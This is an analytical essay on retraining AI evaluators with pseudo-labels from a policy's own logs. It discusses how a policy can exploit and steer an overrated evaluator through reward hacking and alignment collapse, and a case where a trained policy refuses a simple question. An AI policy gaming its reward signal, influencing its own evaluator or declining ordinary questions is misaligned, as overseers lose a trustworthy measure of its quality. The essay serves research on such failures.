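In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) assume that the learner knows the distribution of unlabelled data perfectly, which is an unrealistic advantage. They prove that for simple classifiers on a line, if that distribution is smooth, even this knowledge reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2. They conjecture that something similar holds much more generally. A larger saving requires strong assumptions about how the labels relate to the data. However, *Unlabeled Data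 Does Provably Help* (2013) presents a result in the opposite direction.

The low-density assumption can also mislead a learner when each class forms one clean cluster. In one example from Ben-David and colleagues, the two classes follow bell curves of equal width centred on 0 and 2. The best boundary is at 1, which is the densest point of the combined data. In another, the curves have different widths, and a boundary at the emptiest point between them makes about a quarter more mistakes than the best boundary. They also construct an extreme case in which the low-density boundary makes twice as many mistakes as the best one. None of these examples involves an optimiser, so a developer can't assume that the assumption holds even for the first policy's logs.

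Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008) are more optimistic in *Unlabeled data*. They consider clusters separated by a gap, which can be detected only if the data are dense enough. Unlabelled logs help when the gap is too narrow to detect from the labelled examples but wide enough to detect from the logs. A wider gap is already visible in the labelled examples, so the logs add nothing, and a very narrow one can't be detected even with the logs.

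In d dimensions, n examples are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. In a square with sides of length 1, 1,000 expert labels are about 0.03 apart and a million logs are 0.001 apart, so a gap of 0.01 is visible only in the logs. In 100 dimensions, the spacings are 0.93 and 0.87, so the extra logs make hardly any difference. Language models represent text with far more than 100 numbers, so logs can reveal such gaps only if the outputs vary along a few directions. Chapelle and colleagues call this the *manifold assumption*.

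In the theory of Singh and colleagues, a policy could do harm by filling the gap between clusters with intermediate answers, or by creating a new cluster that contains no expert labels. Their method fits the labels within each cluster separately, so it has no labels to fit in the new one. They prove that when the clusters aren't visible, their method does roughly as well as the best possible method that uses labels alone. But they assume that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, and in the retraining loop the policy changes the distribution of the logs after experts have labelled their sample.

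### Can correct pseudo-labels repair wrong ones?

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) explains how a model can become more accurate than the pseudo-labels it learns from. Its training objective includes a penalty for giving different verdicts on *neighbours*, which are inputs that differ only by small changes or by edits that preserve the label. If most of a mislabelled example's neighbours have correct labels, the training loss is lower when the model agrees with those neighbours than when it reproduces the wrong label.

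This requires *expansion*. Take any small set of examples within one class and add all their neighbours in that class. The enlarged set must be at least c times as common as the original. For pseudo-labels, Wei and colleagues require c to be above 3 and the pseudo-labels to be wrong on less than a third of each class. If μ is the share of examples with a small change that crosses into another class, the new model's error is at most

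2/(c − 1) × (the old error) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

With c = 6, an error of 10% falls to at most 4% plus 2.4μ. The theorem can therefore guarantee a substantial improvement without new expert labels.

In the running example, the evaluator wrongly accepts dialogues. Suppose that each answer is either good or bad, that 30% of dialogues and 60% of ordinary answers are good, and that the evaluator accepts every dialogue but judges ordinary answers correctly. If dialogues are 10% of the logs, the evaluator mislabels 16% of the bad answers, which is within the theorem's limit of one third. Once the policy writes dialogues more than 22% of the time, the evaluator mislabels over a third of the bad answers, and the theorem no longer applies. At 90%, it mislabels 94% of them.

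Expansion can fail even while dialogues are rare. If small edits turn a dialogue only into another dialogue, the bad dialogues have no correctly labelled bad answers among their neighbours. Adding their neighbours to the set of bad dialogues then leaves it unchanged, so c is 1. A developer could connect the styles by rewriting dialogues as ordinary prose and penalising the evaluator when its verdicts on the two versions differ. This seems promising where rewriting preserves quality, but a rewrite that repairs a bad answer would connect bad answers to good ones and increase μ.

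The policy could also increase μ by itself. A proof with one false step may differ from a correct proof by a single line, and a policy trained to satisfy a verifier may write more proofs like this. A penalty for changing the verdict after a small edit could then train the evaluator to ignore the line that contains the false step.

### What happened when unlabelled images did not match

Oliver and colleagues (2018) studied mismatched data in image classification in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. They trained classifiers on 2,400 labelled pictures of six kinds of animal, then added unlabelled pictures from four classes and varied how many of these classes were among the six animals. When the classes did not match, adding the unlabelled pictures could make the classifier worse than using none. They concluded that paying more for labelled data may be better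 than collecting unlabelled data too unrelated to the task.

Semi-supervised learning can still help when the unlabelled data differ from the labelled data. *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch* (2022) reviews many methods designed for this case, and *RealMix* (2019) reports beating a classifier trained only on labels even when the unlabelled images were significantly different. But the images in these studies did not depend on the classifier's mistakes. When an evaluator is retrained on outputs from the policy it scores, the outputs that differ from the labelled data are more likely to be ones it overrates, so their pseudo-labels are wrong.

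The successful reward-model experiment by He and colleagues doesn't test this problem for Llama3-8B or Gemma-2B, because the labelled and unlabelled comparisons for those models came from the same datasets.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a number x measures how well an answer supports its claims, and experts approve an answer exactly when x is above 0. At first, the policy's bad answers are near −2 and its good ones near +2. The evaluator has ten expert labels, five near each value, and its boundary is correctly at 0.

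The policy then trains on the evaluator's scores and learns to add features that the evaluator rewards, such as sources and worked steps. Some bad answers become good, but others move towards 0 without reaching it. The table shows how 1,000 logs might be distributed before and after this training. Each column covers half a unit on either side of the value shown.

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
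| Logs before training | 450 | 45 | 10 | 45 | 450 |
| Logs after training | 100 | 30 | 240 | 280 | 350 |

If the logs are spread evenly within each column, the policy has improved, raising the share of good answers from 50% to 75%. But the logs are now sparsest near −1, a point that separates the remaining old-style answers from the optimised-style ones, and there are bad answers on both sides of it.

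We can calculate what self-training does with these logs. Let the evaluator's score be 1/(1 + exp(−4(x − b))), where b is its boundary and the 4 limits how steeply the score can rise. In each round, the developers give every log a hard label according to its side of the boundary, and then choose the b that minimises cross-entropy loss. On the logs from before training, b stays at 0. On the logs from after training, it moves as follows:

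| Round | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary b | 0 | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.99 | −1.13 |

The boundary settles at about −1.15. The evaluator made no errors at the start, but it now accepts about 140 bad answers in every 1,000.

The drift starts because more logs lie above the boundary than just below it. Raising the scores around 0 therefore reduces the loss on most of the affected logs, and the boundary moves slightly to the left. In the next round, the bad answers it has moved past receive the label "good". The ten expert labels hardly slow this down, because a boundary at −1.15 matches all ten, just as a boundary at 0 does.

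With the limit on weights that Kumar and colleagues recommend, self-training can change an evaluator's verdicts, but in this example it makes correct verdicts wrong. A steeper score would slow the drift, and an evaluator whose score could jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary would not drift at all. The direction of the drift also depends on the logs. If many bad answers lay just below 0 and few answers lay just above it, the boundary would move to the right and the evaluator would start to reject good answers.

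### Fewer bad answers and less variety

The example keeps 100 old-style bad answers, but selection by score could remove nearly all of them. If the developers log only the best-scoring of four answers, the logged answer comes from the lower half of the score range only when all four do, which happens 6% of the time. Training the policy can have a stronger effect. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common at first, and the evaluator scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Let τ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With τ = 0.4, bad answers fall to 12% of the logs. With τ = 0.1, they fall to 0.03%, or about three in 9,000.

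This is good for users, but it makes the logs less informative about the boundary. Once the bad cluster has almost vanished, the widest visible gap may lie between two styles of good answer. Wei and colleagues also prove a result for learning without any labels, which requires the rarer class's share of the data to be more than 2μ. If bad answers are 0.03% of the logs, μ must be below 0.017%.

This may be why extra high-scoring responses made the reward model less accurate in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026). Those experiments used true preferences, so they show the effect of a narrower range of answers without the added effect of wrong pseudo-labels.

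The policy can also lose variety among equally good answers. Suppose it can write in ten styles that experts like equally, but the evaluator's small errors give them scores of 0.80, 0.81 and so on up to 0.89. With a weak penalty of τ = 0.01 and all ten styles equally common at first, the policy eventually uses the top-scoring style for 63% of its answers and the top three for 95%. With τ = 0.1, the top style's share is only 15%. So a strong enough penalty can preserve most of the variety, though the scores then improve more slowly.

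Tight clusters help semi-supervised learning when the outputs in each cluster belong to the same class. Less variety in the policy's outputs produces tighter clusters, but these reflect the policy's habits and can contain both classes. If every medical answer has the same headings, reassuring tone and closing advice, an answer with the wrong dose may sit next to one with the right dose. A confidence threshold would not separate them if the evaluator is equally confident about every answer in the cluster.

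Evidence on how far this happens in practice is indirect. The recommenders that Barlacchi and colleagues simulated reduced variety, but they select existing products and songs rather than writing anything. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) suggests that a policy's answers become closer in quality as it improves. If so, a mixed cluster would be harder to separate, although the mistakes would also matter less if nearly all the answers in it were good.

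### Do small policy updates make the shift gradual?

Gradual self-training is meant for data that shift in small steps, and the policy usually changes only a little in each round. Kumar and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the method's errors can grow, but the result has several conditions. In every round, some linear classifier must separate most of the two classes with a margin. Within each class, no example may have to move further than that margin between one round and the next. The share of each class must also stay the same. Even under these conditions, the limit at least doubles in each round, and it quadruples if examples move by half the margin.

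A policy that improves violates the condition on class shares, because it is trained to write more good answers. In the one-dimensional example, the share of good answers rose from 50% to 75%.

The condition on distance is less obvious. Developers often penalise the policy with the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the probabilities of its outputs have changed. Kumar and colleagues use the Wasserstein-infinity distance, which is the furthest that any example has to move when one round's data are rearranged into the next round's. If 1% of the logs switch to a style unlike anything before, this distance is large even though the probabilities of most outputs have barely changed.

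Self-training failed for this reason when Kumar and colleagues gradually mixed in pictures from the final stage. In their test, handwritten digits ended up rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Mixing gave 33.5% accuracy, about the same as training directly on the final pictures, while rotating the digits gradually gave 87.9%. A KL divergence penalty can therefore keep the policy's updates small without making them gradual in the way self-training requires.

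Some changes in a policy would be gradual in that sense. Answers might become slightly longer or more formal each round while good and bad ones remain distinct. Kumar and colleagues prove a much stronger result for an idealised case of this kind, in which each class is a round cloud of points and unlabelled data is unlimited. If the classifier starts close enough to the best one, and the clouds move slowly compared with the distance between them, self-training finds the best classifier after every step. The clouds must stay apart, so the result would not cover a policy that moves its bad answers towards its good ones.

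*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) also assumes that gradual self-training has an unlabelled sample from every stage between the first data and the last. The loop produces these samples because the developers collect logs in each round. A developer who retrains the evaluator only after many policy updates could still use them, but would have to train on the saved logs in order.

### Where optimisation may separate good from bad

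The gap in the one-dimensional example fills up because the evaluator gives partial credit. Moving an answer from −2 to −0.5 raises its score, so training encourages the move even though experts would still reject the answer. A pass-or-fail reward removes that incentive. If a program is rewarded only when it passes every test, one that fails a single test gets no more reward than one that fails them all. Training then favours answers that clearly pass, and the region around the boundary may stay sparse or become even emptier.

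The evaluator still has to represent outputs in a way that reflects the check. Two programs that differ by one character can have very different test results but almost identical text. An evaluator that runs programs or goes through proofs line by line could put such outputs in different clusters, while one that judges overall appearance probably could not. This may help explain why Shao and colleagues' automated labels for proofs, which relied on checking specific objections, agreed well with expert judgement.

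Even a reliable check covers only what it tests. Programs that pass the same tests may differ in security or readability, and if experts care about those qualities, the cluster of passing programs contains both good and bad ones. Software can check fewer parts of a medical answer, so an evaluator has to rely more on the answer's resemblance to those that experts have already labelled.

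## How does the policy's search for high scores change the evaluator?

Training a policy for high scores changes the logs, and retraining on those logs changes the evaluator. Standard reinforcement learning treats the evaluator as fixed while adjusting the policy, so it leaves out the second effect. Gauthier and colleagues work out the harm this omission causes when every label on the policy's outputs is correct. They propose a remedy, but it requires those labels.

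### The policy moves first

Gauthier and colleagues model the loop as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader acts first and a follower then makes its best response. The policy is the leader and the evaluator is the follower, because developers fit the evaluator to whatever the policy has written. The model suits loops in which the evaluator trains almost to convergence between policy updates.

Let π be the policy's parameters and θ the evaluator's. J(π, θ) is the average score of the policy's outputs, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. θ*(π) is the evaluator with the lowest loss on the outputs of policy π. A policy that took retraining into account would maximise

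F(π) = J(π, θ*(π)).

Since π appears twice, the chain rule gives a gradient with two parts:

dF/dπ = ∂J/∂π + (∂J/∂θ) · (dθ*/dπ).

The first part is the usual policy gradient, which measures how changes in the policy affect the average score if the evaluator stays the same. The second part, the *steering term*, multiplies the effect of the policy's outputs on the retrained evaluator by the effect of the evaluator's change on the average score.

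The steering term can matter even when the usual gradient is zero. For example, the earlier evaluator is too small to distinguish answers that 90% of experts approve from answers that 30% approve. If a share s of the answers is the worse kind, the retrained evaluator gives every answer a score of 0.9 − 0.6s. The usual gradient is zero because both kinds score the same, but the steering term is −0.6, which pushes the policy towards the better kind.

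### Influence functions

Calculating the steering term requires knowing how each output affects the retrained evaluator. *Influence functions*, a tool from robust statistics, estimate this. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to estimate how a model's predictions would change without a particular training example, which avoids retraining the model once per example. The influence of an output x is the rate at which the best parameters change when x gets slightly more weight in training:

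I(x) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x; θ*).

Here ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss on x, and H is the *Hessian*, a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves. An output has a large influence if its loss is steep in a direction where the total loss is fairly flat.

Gauthier and colleagues prove that including the steering term is equivalent to ordinary policy training with a different reward, which they call the *effective reward*:

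h(x) + ḡ · I(x),

where ḡ is the average gradient of the score with respect to the evaluator's parameters. An output earns a bonus if training on it would raise the policy's average score, and a penalty if it would lower it.

In the example with two kinds of answer, suppose both are equally common, so every answer scores 0.6. With a loss of half the squared error, H and ḡ are both 1, and the influence of an answer is its expert approval minus its score, which is −0.3 for the worse kind and +0.3 for the better kind. The effective rewards are therefore 0.3 and 0.9, the shares of experts who approve of each kind.

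This holds more generally, although the argument is ours, not the paper's. Most evaluators include an adjustable constant in their final layer. If that constant is unpenalised, training to convergence with squared error makes the average score equal the average label. So if experts label the policy's outputs, F is the experts' average approval minus the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and a policy that maximised F would maximise what the developers wanted.

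### Alignment collapse

Without the steering term, what the paper calls *alignment collapse* can occur. The policy moves towards outputs that the evaluator overrates. Retraining may correct the evaluator's error on those outputs, but by then the policy has moved to others that the evaluator has not learned to judge.

The loop can also settle on poor outputs. Gauthier and colleagues prove this for a linear evaluator, where outputs are lists of numbers and true quality peaks at a single best output. The evaluator's score keeps rising as an output moves further in the direction of the evaluator's weights, so only the penalty stops the policy. The policy's output always lies in that direction. Training on it can change only the size of the weights, so their initial direction is permanent.

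The problem occurs even when the evaluator starts with a perfect direction. The following calculation uses the settings of the paper's 50-dimensional simulation but omits a very small penalty on the evaluator's weights. The best output has length 3.46 and quality 10. At a distance d from it, quality is 10 · exp(−0.3d²). The policy maximizes the evaluator's score minus a penalty of 0.1r² for an output of length r. If the score is wr, the policy's best choice is r = 5w. The evaluator stops changing when wr equals the true quality of that output. Both conditions hold at r = 4.99, where quality is 4.98 instead of 10.

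The evaluator's score is right for the one output the policy writes, so the evaluator is performatively stable and further retraining would not help. It is wrong about outputs the policy doesn't write, because it would score shorter ones lower although they are better. A policy that included the steering term would maximise true quality minus the penalty, because the retrained evaluator's score always matches true quality. That policy would settle at r = 3.35, where quality is 9.96.

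### Foresighted policy optimisation

The remedy in the paper is *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), which adds the steering correction to the score, multiplied by an adjustable strength γ. It comes in three forms:

| Form | Correction for output x | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | ḡ · I(x) | The inverse Hessian and the true quality of outputs |
| Relaxed | −(h(x) − f*(x)) · ‖∇h(x)‖² | The true quality of every candidate output |
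| Lookahead | hₜ(x) − hₜ₋₁(x) | Two successive versions of the evaluator |

The exact form is impractical for large models. The Hessian of an evaluator with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries.

The relaxed form replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, includes only an output's effect on its own score, and uses the current evaluator instead of a fully retrained one. The formula in the table is for squared error, and ‖∇h(x)‖² measures how strongly one training step on x changes the score of x. The correction is negative for overrated outputs and positive for underrated ones. If experts would approve 30% of the dialogues that the evaluator scores at 0.85, and γ and ‖∇h(x)‖² are both 1, the correction is −0.55 and the reward falls to 0.30.

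Developers don't know f*(x) for every candidate, or they could train the policy on it directly. The lookahead form instead estimates the error from the evaluator's last update. A small training step on x changes x's score by roughly the learning rate times the relaxed correction, so a score that has just fallen was probably too high. Gauthier and colleagues extend both forms to comparisons between two answers, where the correction depends on whether the evaluator is overconfident in one of them.

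### What the experiments found

In the main simulation, outputs have ten dimensions and the evaluator is a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps, and the evaluator then trained on the latest 50 outputs, all labelled with their true quality. Under standard training, the policy moved towards the best output, then drifted away from it. With relaxed FPO, it ended close to the best output, and the result held over five random seeds.

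Using a larger evaluator, with two layers of 256 units, also largely eliminated the collapse under standard training, without any correction. So in this simulation, the missing steering term did serious harm only when the evaluator was too small to represent true quality. Keeping every past output in the training data also let the small evaluator's policy approach the best output, but keeping only the latest 500 did not reliably help.

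The theory uses an influence formula that assumes a strictly convex loss, as *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) points out. Gauthier and colleagues tested this assumption in the simulation by measuring the curvature of their evaluator's loss at 81 points during training, and it was negative in at least one direction every time. The policy gradients from the inverse-Hessian and relaxed corrections still pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports using the relaxation as a substitute for the inverse-Hessian formula, but that formula may be unreliable when the loss is not convex.

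The language model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as the policy. A frozen copy of it, the *preference oracle*, stood in for human experts. The oracle rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the text. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and the method under test selected one. The oracle compared this answer with a reference answer, and the evaluator trained on the result. The policy then trained to imitate the selected answer.

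Gauthier and colleagues tested the trained policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common falsehoods. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the answers in pairs:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
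| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The relaxed result is clearly not due to chance in the judging, but foresight may not be the whole explanation. Relaxed FPO used the oracle's evaluations of all eight candidates in each round, while standard training used only its evaluation of the selected answer. A fairer test would give standard training the same extra information. Some of the relaxed policy's wins may also reflect caution, because the judge had instructions to penalize confident falsehoods and the policy declined to answer in several of the paper's examples. When asked to complete the name of the United Arab Emirates, for instance, it said it had no information.

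The lookahead result is more relevant to developers without an oracle, but it is weak. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. All the training used a single random seed, so the p-value doesn't reflect variation between training runs. Gauthier and colleagues describe their language model experiments as a proof of concept and name two main limitations, the experiments' limited scale and the convexity assumption.

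### When the evaluator supplies the labels

In every configuration, including lookahead FPO, the oracle labelled the selected answers used to train the evaluator. The paper calls the lookahead form "oracle-free" because it chooses among the candidates without using the oracle. We are inferring how these methods would behave with pseudo-labels.

Suppose the evaluator gives a probability of 60% that answer A is better than answer B. Let A's lead be its score minus B's. As with a single answer, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is the evaluator's probability minus the label, and training moves the lead in the opposite direction:

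| Source of the label | If 30% of experts prefer A | If 90% of experts prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3, so the lead shrinks | −0.3, so the lead grows |
| Evaluator, soft | 0, so nothing changes | 0, so nothing changes |
| Evaluator, hard | −0.4, so the lead grows | −0.4, so the lead grows |

A hard pseudo-label always widens the lead of the answer that the evaluator already prefers, whatever experts think.

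A foresighted policy would aim for something different when the previous evaluator supplies the labels. With squared error, the retrained evaluator's average score, F, still equals the average label. If all the labels are soft pseudo-labels, maximising F therefore means maximising the previous evaluator's scores, as standard training does. Suppose instead that experts label a random share a of the policy's outputs. Dialogues, which the previous evaluator scores at 0.85 but only 30% of experts approve, then get an average label of 0.85 − 0.55a. Ordinary answers, correctly scored at 0.60, still average 0.60. Looking one retraining ahead, even a perfectly foresighted policy would prefer dialogues unless experts labelled more than about 45% of its outputs.

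The lookahead correction can fail more badly because it treats any rise in a score as evidence that the score was too low. In the running example, the evaluator has ten expert labels on dialogues, three of them approvals, and scores dialogues at 0.70. The next table shows one round of retraining with 900 logged dialogues, assuming the evaluator has a separate score for them.

| Labels on the 900 dialogues | New score | Lookahead correction |
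|---|---|---|
| Experts, who approve 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Soft pseudo-labels | 0.696 | −0.004 |
| Hard pseudo-labels, no threshold | 0.99 | +0.29 |

With hard labels, the correction rewards the policy for writing the dialogues that the evaluator overrates. With soft labels, it has the right sign but is about ninety times too small, and random differences between retrained evaluators could easily hide it. Increasing γ would magnify both the correction and those differences. The correction is weakest where expert labels are sparse. If ordinary answers, with 990 expert labels and 8,100 logs, were overrated by the same 0.40, their correction would be −0.044, ten times as large as the soft-label correction for the overrated dialogues.

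In the paper's lookahead run, the estimated error had the same sign as the oracle's in 92.7% of cases. The estimate may not be as accurate with pseudo-labels, because the evaluator in that run was learning from the oracle. With hard pseudo-labels, the estimate would tend to indicate that the evaluator was underconfident in the outputs it scores highest, even when it was overconfident.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) studies a more general version of this problem, in which an agent maximises a reward function while still learning it. The paper calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment and is outside the agent's control. The agent cannot manipulate such a process. Training on pseudo-labels does not meet this condition, because the policy's outputs help to train the evaluator that labels its next outputs.

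### Evidence from self-labelled outputs

Two recent experiments trained reward models on their own hard labels for a policy's outputs. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of the highest- and lowest-scored answers, like those in *West-of-N*. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 76.0% before this training and 76.0% or 76.1% after it, depending on the policy. On JudgeBench, one of the six, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.7%. They explain that the method widens the gap between the two answers' scores even when the answers are equally good, so the reward model learns superficial differences.

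Wang and colleagues' own method did better. It labels an answer as good or bad according to whether its score is above or below the reward model's estimate of the average for that prompt, and leaves out answers that score close to that average. Accuracy rose to 76.7% with one policy and 77.3% with another. When they stopped training the policy, accuracy was 76.4% and 76.5%. They argue that the policy's search for high scores is useful because it leads to answers that the reward model misjudges.

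The search may well find such answers, but finding an error doesn't supply the correct label. The benchmarks also use fixed sets of answers, so these gains don't show that the reward model got better at judging what its own policy had learned to write. More encouragingly, a new policy trained with the improved reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions judged by a language model, compared with 51.7% with the original reward model.

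In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) updated only the final layer of a reward model, using pseudo-labels derived from the model's own scores. This raised a Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.5% to 32.0%, but lowered the win rate on summaries of Reddit posts from 75.2% to 67.0%. Extra training on existing preference labels alone lowered the summary win rate to 66.3%, so the pseudo-labels may not have caused the drop.

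Huang and colleagues also gave the reward model access to the policy's internal representations, but still took the labels from the reward model's own scores. The win rate on summaries rose to 81.0%. In a separate test on general preference data, the reward model's accuracy was 77.4% or 78.6%, depending on the policy, compared with 72.3% for the original. Self-labelling can therefore accompany real improvement, perhaps because the policy's representations contain information about quality that the reward model lacked. Those representations would be less useful for correcting an error that the policy and the reward model share.

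## Is it better to keep, replace or accumulate training data between rounds?

To remove an evaluator's existing errors, developers do best to keep the expert labels and discard the old pseudo-labels before each retraining. Research on models that train on their own output often recommends keeping all the data, mainly because that research deals with random error and not with an existing bias.

### Four ways to treat old data

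Suppose the policy writes 9,000 logs a round and the current evaluator gives them soft pseudo-labels. The developers could

- replace everything, so that each evaluator trains only on the newest logs
- keep a fixed set of 1,000 expert labels and replace only the logs
- collect 1,000 fresh expert labels each round and discard all older data
- accumulate everything, adding 1,000 fresh expert labels and the new logs to a growing pool.

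Hardt proves how fast errors shrink in such cases for language models that train on real and generated text, where each model learns to predict the next word from its context. The same calculation applies to an evaluator if the context is an output and the next word is that output's label, "yes" or "no". The calculation assumes unlimited data, so only the proportions of real and generated data matter.

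If expert labels make up 10% of the training data in every round, each round multiplies the error by 0.9, leaving 35% of the initial error after 10 rounds and 12% after 20. Old and new expert labels work equally well here, because with unlimited data any set of them has the same average.

When training data accumulates, each batch of expert labels corrects less of the evaluator's error than the one before. The current evaluator already matches the average label in the pool, so adding more of its own labels leaves that average unchanged, and only fresh expert labels move it. If r fresh expert labels bring the pool to N examples in total, they remove a share r/N of the error. Suppose a pool starts with 10,000 examples and grows by 10,000 each round, including 1,000 expert labels. The first batch of expert labels removes 5% of the error, but the hundredth removes only 0.1% because the pool by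 then holds about a million examples.

When every round adds r expert labels and g logs, the error after t rounds is proportional to t^(−r/(r + g)). Here the exponent is −0.1, and t^(−0.1) is 79% at round 10 and 63% at round 100. The exact figures also depend on the size of the first pool, which is set to 10,000 in the table.

| Treatment of old data | Error left after 10 rounds | After 20 | After 100 |
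|---|---|---|---|
| Replace everything with new logs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed expert labels, new logs | 35% | 12% | 0.003% |
| Fresh expert labels, new logs, nothing older | 35% | 12% | 0.003% |
| Accumulate everything, including fresh expert labels | 81% | 77% | 66% |
| Accumulate logs, with no new expert labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |

So the error halves in about seven rounds if the developers discard old logs, but in about 1,500 if they keep everything. The gap is far wider in sparse regions. If each round adds 10 expert labels and 900 logs on dialogues, the exponent there is −0.011. Halving the error on dialogues then takes 63 rounds if the developers discard old data and more than 10²⁷ if they keep it.

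### Why expert labels in a pool stop correcting

In the last row of the table, the original expert labels stay in the pool, but they correct the evaluator only once. In the running example, the evaluator first scores dialogues at 0.70, and its ten expert labels on dialogues average 0.30. Training on these labels and 900 logs labelled 0.70 lowers the score to 0.6956, which is the average label in the pool. The next 900 logs all receive the label 0.6956, so the average stays there in every later round.

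If the developers instead discard the first 900 logs, they also discard the labels of 0.70. The next training set contains the same ten expert labels and 900 new logs labelled 0.6956, and the score falls to 0.6913. The expert labels can correct the evaluator again in each round because the training set no longer includes the labels that carried its earlier, larger error.

Giving the expert labels in the pool extra weight does not solve the problem. If they always get 10% of the total weight and the other 90% is spread evenly over every pseudo-label so far, we calculate that the error still falls only in proportion to t^(−0.1), with 74% left after 10 rounds. The old pseudo-labels must be discarded, but the old logs can stay if the latest evaluator relabels them. Xu et al. and He et al. both replace all their pseudo-labels in each iteration, which avoids the slow rate.

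In a fifth regime, which combines the advantages of the others, the developers would keep every expert label and replace only the pseudo-labels. If they collected 1,000 expert labels a round, then after ten rounds the training set would contain 10,000 expert labels and 9,000 pseudo-labelled logs, and only 1% of the initial error would be left. This requires no more expert labelling than discarding the expert labels after each round.

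To do this, the developers must know which labels came from experts. Developers of language models often can't tell which web pages a model wrote, and much of the research assumes that they can't. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a formal game in which a generator's own outputs can return among its examples. It proves that this does no harm under the strictest definition of success, which requires success after a fixed number of examples. Under some looser definitions, it makes success impossible where it would otherwise be possible. The developers of an evaluator can avoid uncertainty about where labels came from by recording the source of each one.

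### Why model-collapse research favours accumulation

*Model collapse* is the progressive degradation of generative models trained on their predecessors' output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) present the main case for accumulating data in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, and each model then generated a dataset of the same size for the next one. Loss on held-out original stories rose from one model to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

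A larger training set might have explained the difference, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested a purely synthetic dataset that grew to the size of the pool. The models still got worse, though more slowly. In another test, with models that generate pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

They explain the benefit with a theory of linear regression. The original labels are correct on average but contain random noise, and each new dataset adds noise of the same size. If new data replaces old, the expected squared error after n fits is n times that of the first fit. If the data accumulates, it is

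1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times that of the first fit, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 fits, the error is 100 times its first value in one case and 1.63 times in the other. Accumulation helps because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) studies this limit more generally and points out that a developer need not know which data are synthetic.

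This is consistent with Hardt's result, because the regression theory assumes that the original labels are unbiased. If they were all too high by the same amount, the full bias would remain after any number of fits, whether data were replaced or accumulated. Accumulation prevents new random errors from piling up by retaining the original labels, so it also retains any systematic error in them.

Accumulating data also helps less when the pseudo-labels are soft. In the regression theory, the noise comes from drawing each new label at random, but a soft label is the evaluator's exact score. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention output without random sampling as a question for future work. An evaluator would still vary a little from round to round because its logs are finite.

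Random error matters more if the developers draw yes-or-no pseudo-labels at random to avoid the bias from rounding. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, derive its exact size for a simple language model that trains on fresh real data and samples from its predecessor, with nothing older. Let Rₜ be the expected squared error in round t, nₜ the number of examples and αₜ the share of fresh real data. Then

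Rₜ = (n₀/nₜ)R₀ + (1 − 1/nₜ)(1 − αₜ)²Rₜ₋₁.

The first term is the new random error, and the second is the remaining old error. If the first model trains on 10,000 real examples and each later model trains on 10,000 examples, 10% of them real, the error settles at 5.3 times its initial value. The ratio is lower in the running example because the first evaluator has only 1,000 expert labels. There the error settles at 0.53 times its initial value, and nine tenths of that comes from drawing the pseudo-labels at random. With soft labels, it would settle at about 0.05 times.

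Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove that growing the dataset can remove the error completely. If the share of real data stays constant, it is enough for the dataset to grow without limit. The share can even shrink towards zero, provided that the shares still sum to infinity, as in Hardt's condition, and the sum of 1/nₜ is finite. Without any real data, the dataset has to grow very fast. For image-generating diffusion models, *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) finds that the dataset must grow with the fourth power of the number of generations to keep errors under control.

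### Is a fixed set of real data enough?

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) study retraining that keeps the same real data in every round and adds λ times as many samples from the latest model. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* proves that a model that starts close enough to the best one will converge to it if λ is below ½, or below a stricter limit if even the best model fits the data imperfectly. The running example has nine logs for each expert label, so λ is 9, far above either limit. But this condition is sufficient, not necessary. An evaluator with a separate score for each kind of output converges at any λ, because each round multiplies its error by λ/(1 + λ).

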